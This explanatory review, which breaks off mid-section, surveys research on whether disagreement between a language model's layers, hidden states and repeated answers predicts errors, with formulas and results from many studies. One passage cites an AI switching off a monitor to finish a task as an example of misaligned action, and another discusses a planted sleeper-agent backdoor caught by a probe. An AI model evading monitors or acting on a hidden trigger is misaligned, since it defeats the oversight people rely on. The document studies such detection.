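# Does internal inconsistency in AI models predict later errors and anomalous behaviour?

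## What counts as internal inconsistency, and what would it mean for it to predict behaviour?

Internal inconsistency is the common name for disagreements within a single AI model. A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece at a time. It produces each piece through a long chain of calculations, whose intermediate results can point to different answers. The model can also answer the same question differently on two occasions, or give several answers that cannot all be true. Researchers ask whether these inconsistencies accompany errors because people often cannot check a model's answer when they rely on it. A warning sign within the model would be available even when nobody knows the correct answer.

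### From tokens to an answer

The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a type of network that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a stack of layers around one shared channel. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through the layers in turn. The list that the model holds for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 1,600 numbers in each list and 48 layers, according to nostalgebraist's forum post *interpreting GPT* (2020).

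Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the hidden state for "it" can take on what the text has established about the thing "it" refers to. A feed-forward network then works on each token separately and often supplies remembered facts. Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its result, which is why researchers speak of a residual stream: the running hidden state that every layer reads and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the work of layer ℓ as

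$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the incoming hidden state, Attn and MLP are the additions from attention and the feed-forward network, and $h'_\ell$ is the hidden state after attention has made its addition.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A model that reasons in writing before it answers works the same way. Its trace, the reasoning it writes in one attempt, becomes input for whatever it writes next.

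*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that, because the layers only add, the final scores are a sum of contributions from every attention and feed-forward part. Some contributions may raise the score of "Rome" while others raise that of "Paris". A useful measure of disagreement therefore has to distinguish unusual conflict from the disagreement that is normal before the network finishes computing.

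### Reading and changing hidden states

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in the same post, decodes a hidden state from a middle layer as if it came from the last one. This shows which token the model would rank highest if computation stopped there. For the fragment "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gives the continuation "oreceptor" partway through GPT-2 and the correct "oregressive" in later layers. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) applies the lens to multiple-choice questions and records the scores of options A, B, C and D at every layer.

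The logit lens can show disagreement between layers where there is none, because middle layers may organise information in a form that the final decoding step does not fit. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in one model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically favours some tokens over others until the very end of the network. To correct for this, the paper introduces the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer to match the model's final output. Barez and colleagues warn that these translations can obscure intermediate steps and yield predictions that resemble the final one. A count of disagreeing layers based on the tuned lens can therefore miss real disagreement.

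A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from hidden states, such as whether a statement is true. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but not that later layers use it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely tends to accompany the property. As one check, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels to see how much of its accuracy remains.

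A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, doesn't need labelled examples of a chosen property. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and many features track one recognisable concept, such as the colour red or words of praise. The dictionary is one of several possible ways to describe a model's internals. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the ordinary neurons of the feed-forward networks give an equally sparse description.

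Unlike reading, steering and patching change hidden states while the model runs. Steering adds a chosen direction, at a chosen strength, to the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues cite work in which subtracting a "sentiment" direction made a model write text of the opposite sentiment. Patching replaces hidden states, or the output of one component, with those from another run. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues' primer, a patch from a second prompt changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a patch's effect by how closely the patched run reproduces the output of the run the patch came from.

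### Five kinds of inconsistency

Layers can favour different answers within a single pass through the network. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, turned this into a score. They decode an answer from every layer with the logit lens and count how many layers agree with the last:

$$\text{InternalConsistency} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{L}\}$$

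Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the answer decoded at layer $\ell$, and the indicator is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If a 32-layer model answers "True" and 24 of the 31 earlier layers also decode to "True", the score is 24/31, or 0.77. Bias in the lens affects this score. On one logic task, the next-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, gave "True" more than 90% probability whatever the question, so Xie and colleagues rebalanced each layer's predictions before counting matches.

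A hidden state can also conflict with the stated answer, as when a model answers that a claim is true while a probe on its middle layers classifies the claim as false. This differs from a count of layers because the probe may detect information that the logit lens would not decode as the word "false" at any layer. The probe itself may also be wrong, which adds a second source of error.

Disagreement between repeated attempts can be measured without access to a model's hidden states. Language models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so the same question can yield different answers. In *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) asked Llama3-8B-Instruct five times to count the full stops in a short string of punctuation and got 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3. In another of their examples, GPT-4o gave 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Which set is less consistent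 depends on the measure. Variance, which grows with the distance between answers, is higher for the first set (0.64 against 0.24). Entropy, which ignores distance and measures how evenly the answers split, is higher for the second (0.97 bits against 0.72). The share of distinct answers, which is also used as a measure, is two in five for both.

A model's answers to different questions can contradict each other. For example, it might answer that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, that the Rhine is longer than the Elbe, and that the Elbe is longer than the Danube. At least one of these answers must be false, and a reader can tell this without knowing the rivers' lengths. Disagreement between layers doesn't guarantee that any of the model's answers is false, because later layers can correct a wrong answer from a middle layer.

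The last kind of inconsistency is in a model's picture of its environment. A model that gives directions might treat a street as running north on one route and east on another. Each route may look sensible by itself, but no single map fits both. Researchers generally look for this kind of inconsistency by comparing many outputs and checking whether a single coherent layout could account for them all.

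The field's terms blur these distinctions. Xie and colleagues use "internal consistency" to mean agreement between layers, whereas Liang and colleagues apply it to written responses, the choice of single tokens and hidden states. In the full-stop experiment, Liang and colleagues also tried five methods of choosing the next token, which gave 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4. They then left only one attention unit active in a given layer, and across six such choices the model favoured 0, 0, 5, 4, 4 and 4. One question to one model proves little, but the three sets of numbers differ enough that a result about one kind of consistency should not be treated as a result about another. Liang and colleagues also sort measures by whether they need access to outputs alone, token scores or hidden states. Measures based on repeated attempts or logical clashes need only outputs, so "internal" there means within one model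 and does not refer to its hidden states.

### Kinds of failure

The simplest outcome to predict is a wrong answer to a question with a known solution. In an example from Liang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the claim that 1.11 is bigger than 1.9. Such errors are easy to count, so Xie and colleagues use true-or-false questions in their tests.

A model can repeat itself, contradict an earlier step or abandon sound reasoning in its trace and still reach the right answer. An orderly trace can also start from a false premise and end in an error.

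The model that gives directions may do well on familiar routes but fail when conditions change, such as when a road closes. Its ordinary test scores would not reveal this problem, so an internal warning would be useful.

Misaligned action is behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, such as switching off a monitor to finish a task. A model could act this way without being mistaken about anything and without any conflict between its layers or judgements. Evidence that inconsistency accompanies arithmetic mistakes is therefore weak evidence that it would accompany deliberate misconduct.

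### Scoring a warning signal

Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to report how well a signal separates failures from successes. It is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, with ties counted as half. Suppose a model gives three wrong answers with inconsistency scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four right answers with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The score of 0.9 is higher than those of all four right answers, while 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than three. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value well below 0.5 means that failures tend to score as more consistent than successes. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and not on how common failures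 are, so a signal with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers may read the confidence from the model's output or compute it from the model's scores. A model can have good calibration without good ranking, or the reverse. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the AUROC of its confidence is 0.5 because the confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

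Xie and colleagues use "calibration" in a looser sense, closer to ranking. They look for a score that is higher for one answer than for another exactly when the first is more likely to be correct. Such a score can still be a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, so an answer with a consistency of 0.77 need not have a 77% chance of being right.

### Correlation, added value and cause

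"Inconsistency predicts failure" can mean three things, which differ considerably in strength. The weakest is correlation: wrong answers tend to have higher inconsistency scores than right ones. An AUROC above 0.5 is enough to support this, provided it is measured on fresh examples. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, class a correlation on the data that produced the signal as weak evidence of prediction, and performance on unseen data against a relevant baseline as moderate. The strongest grade requires tests of generalisation and calibration, and checks for confounding, where a third factor drives both the signal and the failure. The researchers wrote this scale for features of sparse autoencoders, but nothing in it is specific to those features.

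A stronger claim is that the signal appears early and improves predictions based on other information. Hard questions may produce longer traces, more errors and more disagreement between layers. If so, trace length might predict errors as well as the disagreement does. To test this, researchers can predict errors from the visible text, its length and the difficulty of the problem, then add the internal signal and see whether the predictions improve. The signal may not help. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which tools for reading hidden states gave AI agents no advantage over the transcript alone in predicting how a model would behave in altered situations.

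How early a warning comes depends on when researchers measure inconsistency. Xie and colleagues compute their score at the answer token, after the model has written its whole reasoning trace. Such a score can help someone choose between finished attempts or withhold a doubtful answer, but it comes too late to interrupt reasoning that is starting to go wrong. Interrupting it requires a long enough lead time, which is the interval between a readable warning and the visible failure.

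The strongest claim is that inconsistency causes the failure. If it does, then for the same question, introducing an inconsistency should increase errors and removing it should reduce them. Researchers can test this with patching and steering. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes such interventions as tests of whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour, with results that hold for a specified range of inputs.

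Even a successful intervention can mislead researchers about how a model normally reaches its answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which a patch changed the model's answer through a route that the network did not use before the intervention. Researchers can also overlook a component that the model does use. Networks often hold the same information in several places, so removing one component can leave the output unchanged because another fills in.

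A warning signal can be useful without causing the behaviour it predicts. Barez and colleagues discuss a linear probe on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt, set off harmful behaviour. The probe detected the triggered cases with an AUROC of over 99%, although the examples used to define it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. That may be enough for a filter, but it doesn't show what produces the behaviour. The fault was also planted deliberately, and the internal difference between triggered and ordinary inputs was large enough to show up along many directions in the hidden states. This may not be true of failures that nobody planted.

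## When a model's layers disagree, is the answer more likely to be wrong?

If a middle layer favours the right answer but the last layer favours a wrong one, the later layers introduced the error. Researchers studying layer disagreement first looked for such cases and tried to correct them. Later studies tested whether the amount of disagreement predicts which answers are wrong.

### Late layers can spoil an answer or supply it

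Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, deliberately induced errors that arise in a model's later layers. They gave language models up to 40 solved examples of a classification task, such as labelling sentences as positive or negative, and then asked for the label of a new text. Some prompts had correct labels, while others had swapped ones, so that positive sentences were labelled "negative" and vice versa. They then used the logit lens to decode an answer at every layer. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, accuracy in the early layers was similar for both kinds of prompt. On all but two datasets, it diverged between layers 13 and 14. From there, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels and fall with swapped ones.

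Switching off every layer after the 16th raised GPT-J's accuracy on the swapped prompts from 37.4% to 47.7%. Switching off only the attention parts of those layers helped nearly as much (47.6%), while switching off only the feed-forward parts hardly helped (38.0%). Halawi and colleagues traced much of the lost accuracy to a few late attention units that attend to the examples and copy their false labels. This is causal evidence that late computation produced the errors, at least in GPT-J. The same intervention helped GPT2-XL less (42.0% to 44.6%), and its effect on GPT-NeoX was within the margin of error (45.2% to 46.1%). When the labels were correct, it lowered GPT-J's accuracy slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%.

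In the same year, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, treated late changes as a source of correct facts. In their illustration, a model has to name the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while the correct "Olympia" gains probability in the higher ones. DoLa, their method for choosing tokens, finds the layer M whose predictions differ most from those of the last layer N, and favours the tokens that have gained most in between:

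$$\text{score}(x) = \log \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}, \qquad M = \arg\max_{j}\ \text{JSD}(q_N, q_j)$$

Here $q_j(x)$ is the probability of token $x$ decoded at layer $j$. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero for two identical sets of probabilities and grows as they differ more. To exclude absurd tokens, the method keeps only tokens whose probability at the last layer is at least a tenth of the top token's.

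On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points across four sizes of Meta's LLaMA. On school arithmetic problems, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.8. Chuang and colleagues also traced LLaMA-7B's predictions layer by layer for one answer about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The predictions were still changing in the last few layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", both correct, but had settled by the middle layers for words such as "was" and "the". A detector that treated strong disagreement between layers as a warning would have flagged the two correct facts.

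### Counting the layers that agree

Neither study tested whether the amount of disagreement separates right answers from wrong ones. Xie and colleagues did, using the share of layers whose decoded answer matches the final one. To correct a layer's lean towards one option, they find its median probability of "True" across the dataset and count the layer as answering "True" only when its probability reaches that median. The general form of the score gives each layer a weight $w_\ell$:

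$$\text{InternalConsistency}_w = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} w_\ell\, \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{L}\}$$

In the basic version, all the weights are equal. The bias correction requires a batch of questions, about half of which are true, so the method can't score one user's question in isolation.

One of their logic puzzles consists of rules about invented creatures. Polly is a jompus, jompuses are tumpuses, tumpuses are yumpuses, and no yumpus is amenable. Is Polly amenable? Mistral-7B, an open model, produced several traces for this puzzle. The trace with the highest layer agreement, 0.875, followed the chain correctly to "False". The trace with the lowest, 0.656, went wrong at its second step, where it stated that jompuses are impuses, a rule that isn't in the puzzle. It then applied a rule that is in the puzzle, that impuses are amenable, and answered "True". About two-thirds of the layers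 still agreed with this wrong answer.

The main experiment covered two sizes of Llama-2 and two Mistral models on four sets of true-or-false questions. One set tests reading comprehension, one involves working out whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, and two require logical deduction. Each model generated 40 traces per question, and the most common answer won the vote. Xie and colleagues then weighted each trace's vote by its layer agreement. For comparison, they also weighted votes by the output margin, the gap in probability between the two leading answers at the last layer. The table gives average accuracy in percent when the models reasoned step by step.

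| Model | Plain vote | Weighted by output margin | Weighted by layer agreement | Layer agreement with tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.8 | 62.2 | 62.4 | 63.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 68.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 76.8 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 81.1 |

For Llama-2-7B, the basic measure added only 0.6 points to plain voting, while the tuned measure in the last column added 2.0. The tuned measure allows some layers to count more than others, with weights that the researchers fitted on 500 questions with known answers from each dataset. The other three models got most of their gain from the basic measure. But when prompts had the model first break each question into simpler ones, the basic measure added between 0.1 and 1.2 points, and the tuned one between 1.3 and 3.6. Averaged over all four models and both styles of prompt, the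 basic measure added 0.9 points and the tuned one 2.2.

Tuning probably helps because the early layers are mostly noise. After the bias correction, a layer with no information about the question still matches the final answer about half the time, whether that answer is right or wrong. Such layers dilute the score, and tuning can reduce their weight. Weights fitted on one set of logic puzzles also worked almost as well on the other three datasets as weights fitted on those datasets, so a user might not need labelled examples of every new kind of question.

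The output margin is the more demanding comparison because it uses nothing from the middle layers. The basic measure beat the margin by only 0.3 points on average, and did worse than it on three of the four models with the simpler-questions prompts. The middle layers therefore added little to the information from the last layer in this test. But voting is an indirect test, since changing the weights matters only when the vote is close, so a signal could separate right traces from wrong ones better than these gains suggest.

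### Why written reasoning lowers agreement

Writing out the reasoning made the models more accurate but lowered the agreement between their layers, so a warning threshold set on direct answers would raise too many alarms on reasoned ones. Among the written traces, however, those that ended in a wrong answer tended to have less agreement than those that ended in a right one.

To see where the disagreement comes from, Xie and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B to tell true propositions from false ones at each layer and each step of the reasoning. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, which suggests that the written steps supplied useful information. At the last two steps, accuracy differed noticeably between the middle and later layers, which the researchers took as a sign that the middle layers hold information the later ones don't fully use.

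Their explanation is a mismatch between the two parts of a layer, attention and the feed-forward network. They measured how strongly the answer token attends to the background text, the question and the written reasoning. In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, attention to the question and the reasoning was strongest in the middle layers. They then examined the directions that each feed-forward network can add to the hidden state, and selected the 0.1% most similar to the direction that separates the model's "True" answers from its "False" ones. Most of these were in later layers. On this account, the model gathers evidence mostly in the middle layers but forms its answer mostly in later ones, and some of the evidence is lost in between.

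The evidence for this account is correlational, because the researchers didn't switch off or patch any of these parts to see whether agreement changed. The account also doesn't explain why layers disagree more on wrong answers, since a model that gathers evidence in its middle layers and forms its answer in its late layers should show disagreement on right answers too.

### Penalising unstable wording

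A measure based on "True" and "False" can't be applied directly to free text. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, avoid the problem by comparing hidden states directly, without decoding them into words. Their method, CoCoA, takes a span of several tokens and averages the tokens' hidden states at each layer. It then computes how far these averages differ across the middle third of the network. One version compares neighbouring layers:

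$$\text{ConMLDS}(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=m}^{n-1}\left(1 - \cos(H_{S,j}, H_{S,j+1})\right)$$

The other compares each middle layer with the last:

$$\text{fMLDS}(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=m}^{n}\left(1 - \cos(H_{S,j}, H_{S,L})\right)$$

$H_{S,j}$ is the average hidden state of span $S$ at layer $j$, layers $m$ to $n$ are the $N$ middle layers, and $L$ is the last layer. The cosine is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge.

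CoCoA steps in only where several next tokens are plausible. It continues the text from each of them and selects the span with the highest value of

$$\log p_S\,[1 + \alpha \cdot \text{MLDS}(S)]$$

where $p_S$ is the span's probability, MLDS is either disagreement score and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and that the likelier of two spans has a log probability of −2.0 and a disagreement of 0.3. Its value is −2.6. A rival with −2.2 and 0.1 comes to −2.42 and wins, although the model considers it less probable.

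On TruthfulQA, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Llama-3.1-8B's combined score for truth and informativeness was 37.8% with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and 50.2% with CoCoA. CoCoA beat DeCoRe, which contrasts the model with a deliberately weakened copy of itself, by only 1.6 points. Part of CoCoA's gain over greedy decoding also doesn't come from measuring layer disagreement. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the penalty for disagreement, so CoCoA chooses between whole spans by probability alone, and it still scores 42.2%. The penalty can account for the remaining 8 points.

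CoCoA didn't improve every model. Mistral-7B gained 3.5 points, but Qwen-2.5-14B fell from 42.7% to 40.2% and Qwen-2.5-32B from 52.2% to 51.9%. Subbalakshmi and colleagues obtained better figures for both Qwen models when they excluded every reply of "I have no comment". That comparison is hard to interpret because each method is then scored only on the questions it answered, and the 14B model gave no answer to 37% of questions with CoCoA, against 22.5% with greedy decoding. DoLa did far worse on the Qwen models in the same tests, reducing the 14B model's score to 27.5%. Neither DoLa, which rewards change in the late layers, nor CoCoA, which penalises instability in the middle layers, gave a reliable gain across model families.

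The choice of layers mattered. When Subbalakshmi and colleagues computed disagreement over all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 42.8%, barely above the 42.2% without any penalty. Using only layers 10 to 21 raised it to 48.1%. Most of any useful signal in the disagreement is lost when the measure includes the changes that every answer undergoes near the start and end of the network.

### Conflict or ordinary computation?

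Those routine changes are large. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to follow predictions through four open models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens came from the ten most common in English, such as determiners and prepositions, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. A common word is the best guess when there is little context to go on. The models replaced roughly 60 to 80% of these early guesses before the last layer.

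A second kind of routine change appeared on multiple-choice questions. The valid options A, B, C and D rose to the top of the ranking in about the first half of the network. The leading option then kept switching in the second half, with some bias towards A before the final answer. On a sentiment task, the models favoured "positive", on average, up to the last layer. Gupta and colleagues checked the two phases by patching hidden states from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice one. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one. The phases therefore come from the model's computation and not from the lens.

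A switch from A to C between two layers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one part of the model has better information than another. A detector would have to compare the amount of disagreement with what is usual for that model, kind of question and depth. Difficulty complicates even this comparison. Gupta and colleagues found that predictions of nouns and verbs settle in later layers than predictions of function words and punctuation.

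The logit lens can overcount or undercount the layers that agree. *PatchLens* (2026), a study of how to present interpretability tools to non-experts, explains that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. Information that the model relies on may also never appear as a top-ranked token. The final decoding step fits the early layers worst, so *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, restricts its analysis to the last ten layers.

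The tuned lens gives less erratic readings of early layers than the logit lens, but Barez and colleagues cite evidence that it also skips over more of the intermediate computation. The same model answering the same question could therefore show high disagreement between layers under one lens and low disagreement under the other. CoCoA compares hidden states without using either lens, but two hidden states can point in different directions and still favour the same answer.

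### Late revision in reasoning models

The models in these experiments are small and several years old, or were not built for long reasoning. In newer tests on reasoning models, which write long traces before they answer, the relationship is often the opposite. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) decode every token of a trace at every layer and find the first layer at which the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final prediction is 0.5 or less. They call a token a deep-thinking token if that layer is in about the last 15% of the layers. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in the trace.

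The researchers tested eight variants of open reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on three mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. In 30 of the 32 combinations of model and test, traces with more late revision were more accurate. The average correlation was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect positive relationship, 0 is none and −1 is a perfect negative one. It was 0.61 for the best measure of output confidence and 0.59 for a preference for shorter traces. These correlations are higher than they would be for single traces, because the researchers sorted the traces into five groups and correlated the groups' averages.

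Length may also explain part of the result. The ratio's denominator is the number of tokens, so a long trace full of easy words scores low. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a wrong solution used 27,724 tokens and scored 13.9%, while a correct solution to the same problem used 3,725 tokens and scored 19.0%. Setting GPT-OSS-120B to reason for longer lowered its ratio but improved its accuracy, so scores from different reasoning settings aren't comparable.

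Comparing traces for the same problem is more convincing because it holds difficulty constant. Chen and colleagues took 48 traces for each problem and let only the half with the highest ratios vote. With GPT-OSS-120B, this raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 92.7% to 94.7%. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain is less than one problem. On the other three tests, accuracy rose by between zero and 0.9 points. Accuracy did not fall on any of the four tests even though half the traces were discarded, which would be surprising if late revision were a sign of error.

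This need not contradict Xie and colleagues, who looked only at the final "True" or "False". The reasoning is complete by then, and layers that still disagree may indicate uncertainty about the answer. Chen and colleagues average over the whole trace, where the tokens that settle late include results that follow an equals sign. Late settling there may indicate that the model is still computing the result. Researchers would have to apply both measures to the same traces to test this explanation.

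The direction of the relationship also depends on the distance measure. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis of GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME with two other measures. The correlation with accuracy was 0.87 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and 0.63 with the cosine distance between hidden states. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related but asymmetric measure, it was −0.70, which would suggest that late revision predicts failure. On a second competition, the correlations were 0.90, 0.17 and 0.41, respectively. Chen and colleagues suggest that the Kullback–Leibler version is numerically unstable when early predictions are spread over many tokens.

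Unusually low and unusually high disagreement between layers may both be signs of error. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, averaged the divergence between late layers and the last one over each reasoning step of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They added irrelevant remarks to arithmetic problems and found that steps misled by a remark had unusually low divergence, as though the model had matched a familiar pattern without working the step out. They then examined sequences in which divergence jumped to an extreme value. The step before the jump was often correct, and the step at the jump introduced an error. A single threshold on divergence would miss one of these two kinds of mistake.

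The last layer may be the best one to use for flagging a finished answer as likely wrong. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) used the logit lens to compute the model's uncertainty at each layer for both sound and hallucinated predictions. The uncertainty of the two groups began to differ several layers before the end, but the gap was largest at the last layer.

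## Do hidden states register errors that the answer does not show?

Uncertainty at the last layer can flag a doubtful answer only if it shows in the model's token scores. Hidden states hold more information than those scores, and researchers can train a linear probe on them to separate right answers from wrong ones. When such a probe flags an error that the model states with full confidence, the hidden states and the answer are in conflict. But a probe can also succeed by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything about the particular answer, and most disputes in this area are about which of the two a probe is doing.

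### Right answers that models rarely give

Early error probes usually read the hidden state at the end of the question or at the last token of the reply. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, read it at the token that determines whether the reply is right, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, switching from the last token to this one raised the probe's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia questions, from 0.82 to 0.92 on a test of gender bias, and from 0.74 to 0.92 on arithmetic word problems.

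Some of this information is also in the output. For the same model, the lowest token score in the answer gave AUROCs of 0.75, 0.53 and 0.71 on the three tests, so the probe added a lot. But for the base version of Llama3-8B, the lowest token probability in the answer detected trivia errors as well as the probe did (0.82 for both).

Orgad and colleagues tested whether the probe could find right answers that the model seldom gives. They sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", which is correct, once. The probe rated "Blaenavon" highest. Across all trivia questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but the right one at least once, the probe's top-rated answer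 was correct in 53% of cases, compared with 15% for a random pick and 11% for the model's single most probable answer.

The probe also lowered accuracy on some questions. On those the model usually but not always answered correctly, a majority vote was right 99% of the time and the probe 89%. Over all the trivia questions, the probe reached 71%, against 67% for the majority vote. With the base version of Mistral-7B, the probe did slightly worse than the vote (62% against 65%).

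In the Welsh example, the probe rated "Blaenavon" highly after the model had already written it, which shows that the probe could identify a right answer once one was written. It doesn't show that the model holds the right answer while writing the wrong one, though the example is often taken to mean that. The selection test doesn't address whether the hidden state at "Caerleon" contained any trace of "Blaenavon".

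Confident mistakes were also the hardest to detect. Orgad and colleagues trained further probes to predict how a model's 30 answers to a trivia question would vary. The probes were good at identifying questions that drew many different answers (AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 across four models) but poor at identifying those that drew one persistent wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). On trivia, then, hidden states register general uncertainty much better than a consistent error.

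### Mistakes that begin before the first step

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on artificial word problems, for which they knew what quantities the model would need to work out. For natural questions, researchers can only guess at these intermediate steps. A typical problem describes how the numbers of classrooms and backpacks in several schools depend on each other, then asks for one of those numbers. Only some of the quantities described are needed for the answer.

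They trained probes to read, for any quantity, whether the answer depends on it and whether the model has what it needs to compute that quantity next. The probes were nearly linear. To specify a quantity, they appended its name to the text and allowed a small trainable change to the input. They ran the same procedure on an untrained network to check that the information came from the model and not from the probe's training.

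The clearest early signal was of unnecessary calculations. In correct solutions to the longest problems, the model computed 1,566 quantities it didn't need. At the end of the question, before the solution began, the probe had classed 1,196 of them (76%) as necessary. The probe's accuracy across all quantities in these problems was 92%. A person reading the probe could therefore have predicted many of the unnecessary calculations.

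For wrong answers, Ye and colleagues located the first quantity at which each solution went wrong and read the probe just before the model wrote that step. In 317 of 671 cases on the longest problems (47%), the probe correctly showed that the quantity was not a valid next step, but the model computed it anyway, so the hidden state conflicted with the output. In the other 53%, the hidden state contained the same mistake as the text, and a detector that looks for disagreement between the two would miss these cases.

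Other researchers skip the reasoning entirely and predict success from the question. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. They averaged the states for questions that the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and used the difference as a direction:

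$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. A question with a higher score lies closer to those the model tends to answer correctly.

In six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the direction predicted success on trivia with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83. For five of the six, a classifier that used only a separate OpenAI model's numerical summary of the question's wording did better. The direction did better on new kinds of question. When the researchers applied the trivia direction to questions about which country a city is in, it scored 0.73 to 0.88, while the wording classifier scored 0.66 to 0.71. This suggests that wording indicates which trivia questions are hard, while hidden states also contain some information about what the particular model can recall.

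The trivia direction failed on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60. It worked on single sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" (0.78 to 0.86), so numbers alone did not cause the failure. Hidden states do carry some signal about mathematics. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate direction on each dataset, each direction did reasonably well on questions from its own dataset. The trivia direction seems to track whether the model can recall a fact, which is a poor guide to whether it will carry out a calculation correctly.

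Hidden states also partly predict whether a model will write correct computer code before it starts writing. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's first attempt will pass its tests, compared with 0.657 when predicting from prompt length. These forecasts are made before there is an answer for the hidden state to contradict, so a forecast of failure is evidence of a conflict only if the model then answers confidently.

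### Errors in written reasoning

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for exactly that combination. They had nine open models solve competition mathematics problems step by step and trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of each trace:

$$p(\text{error} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

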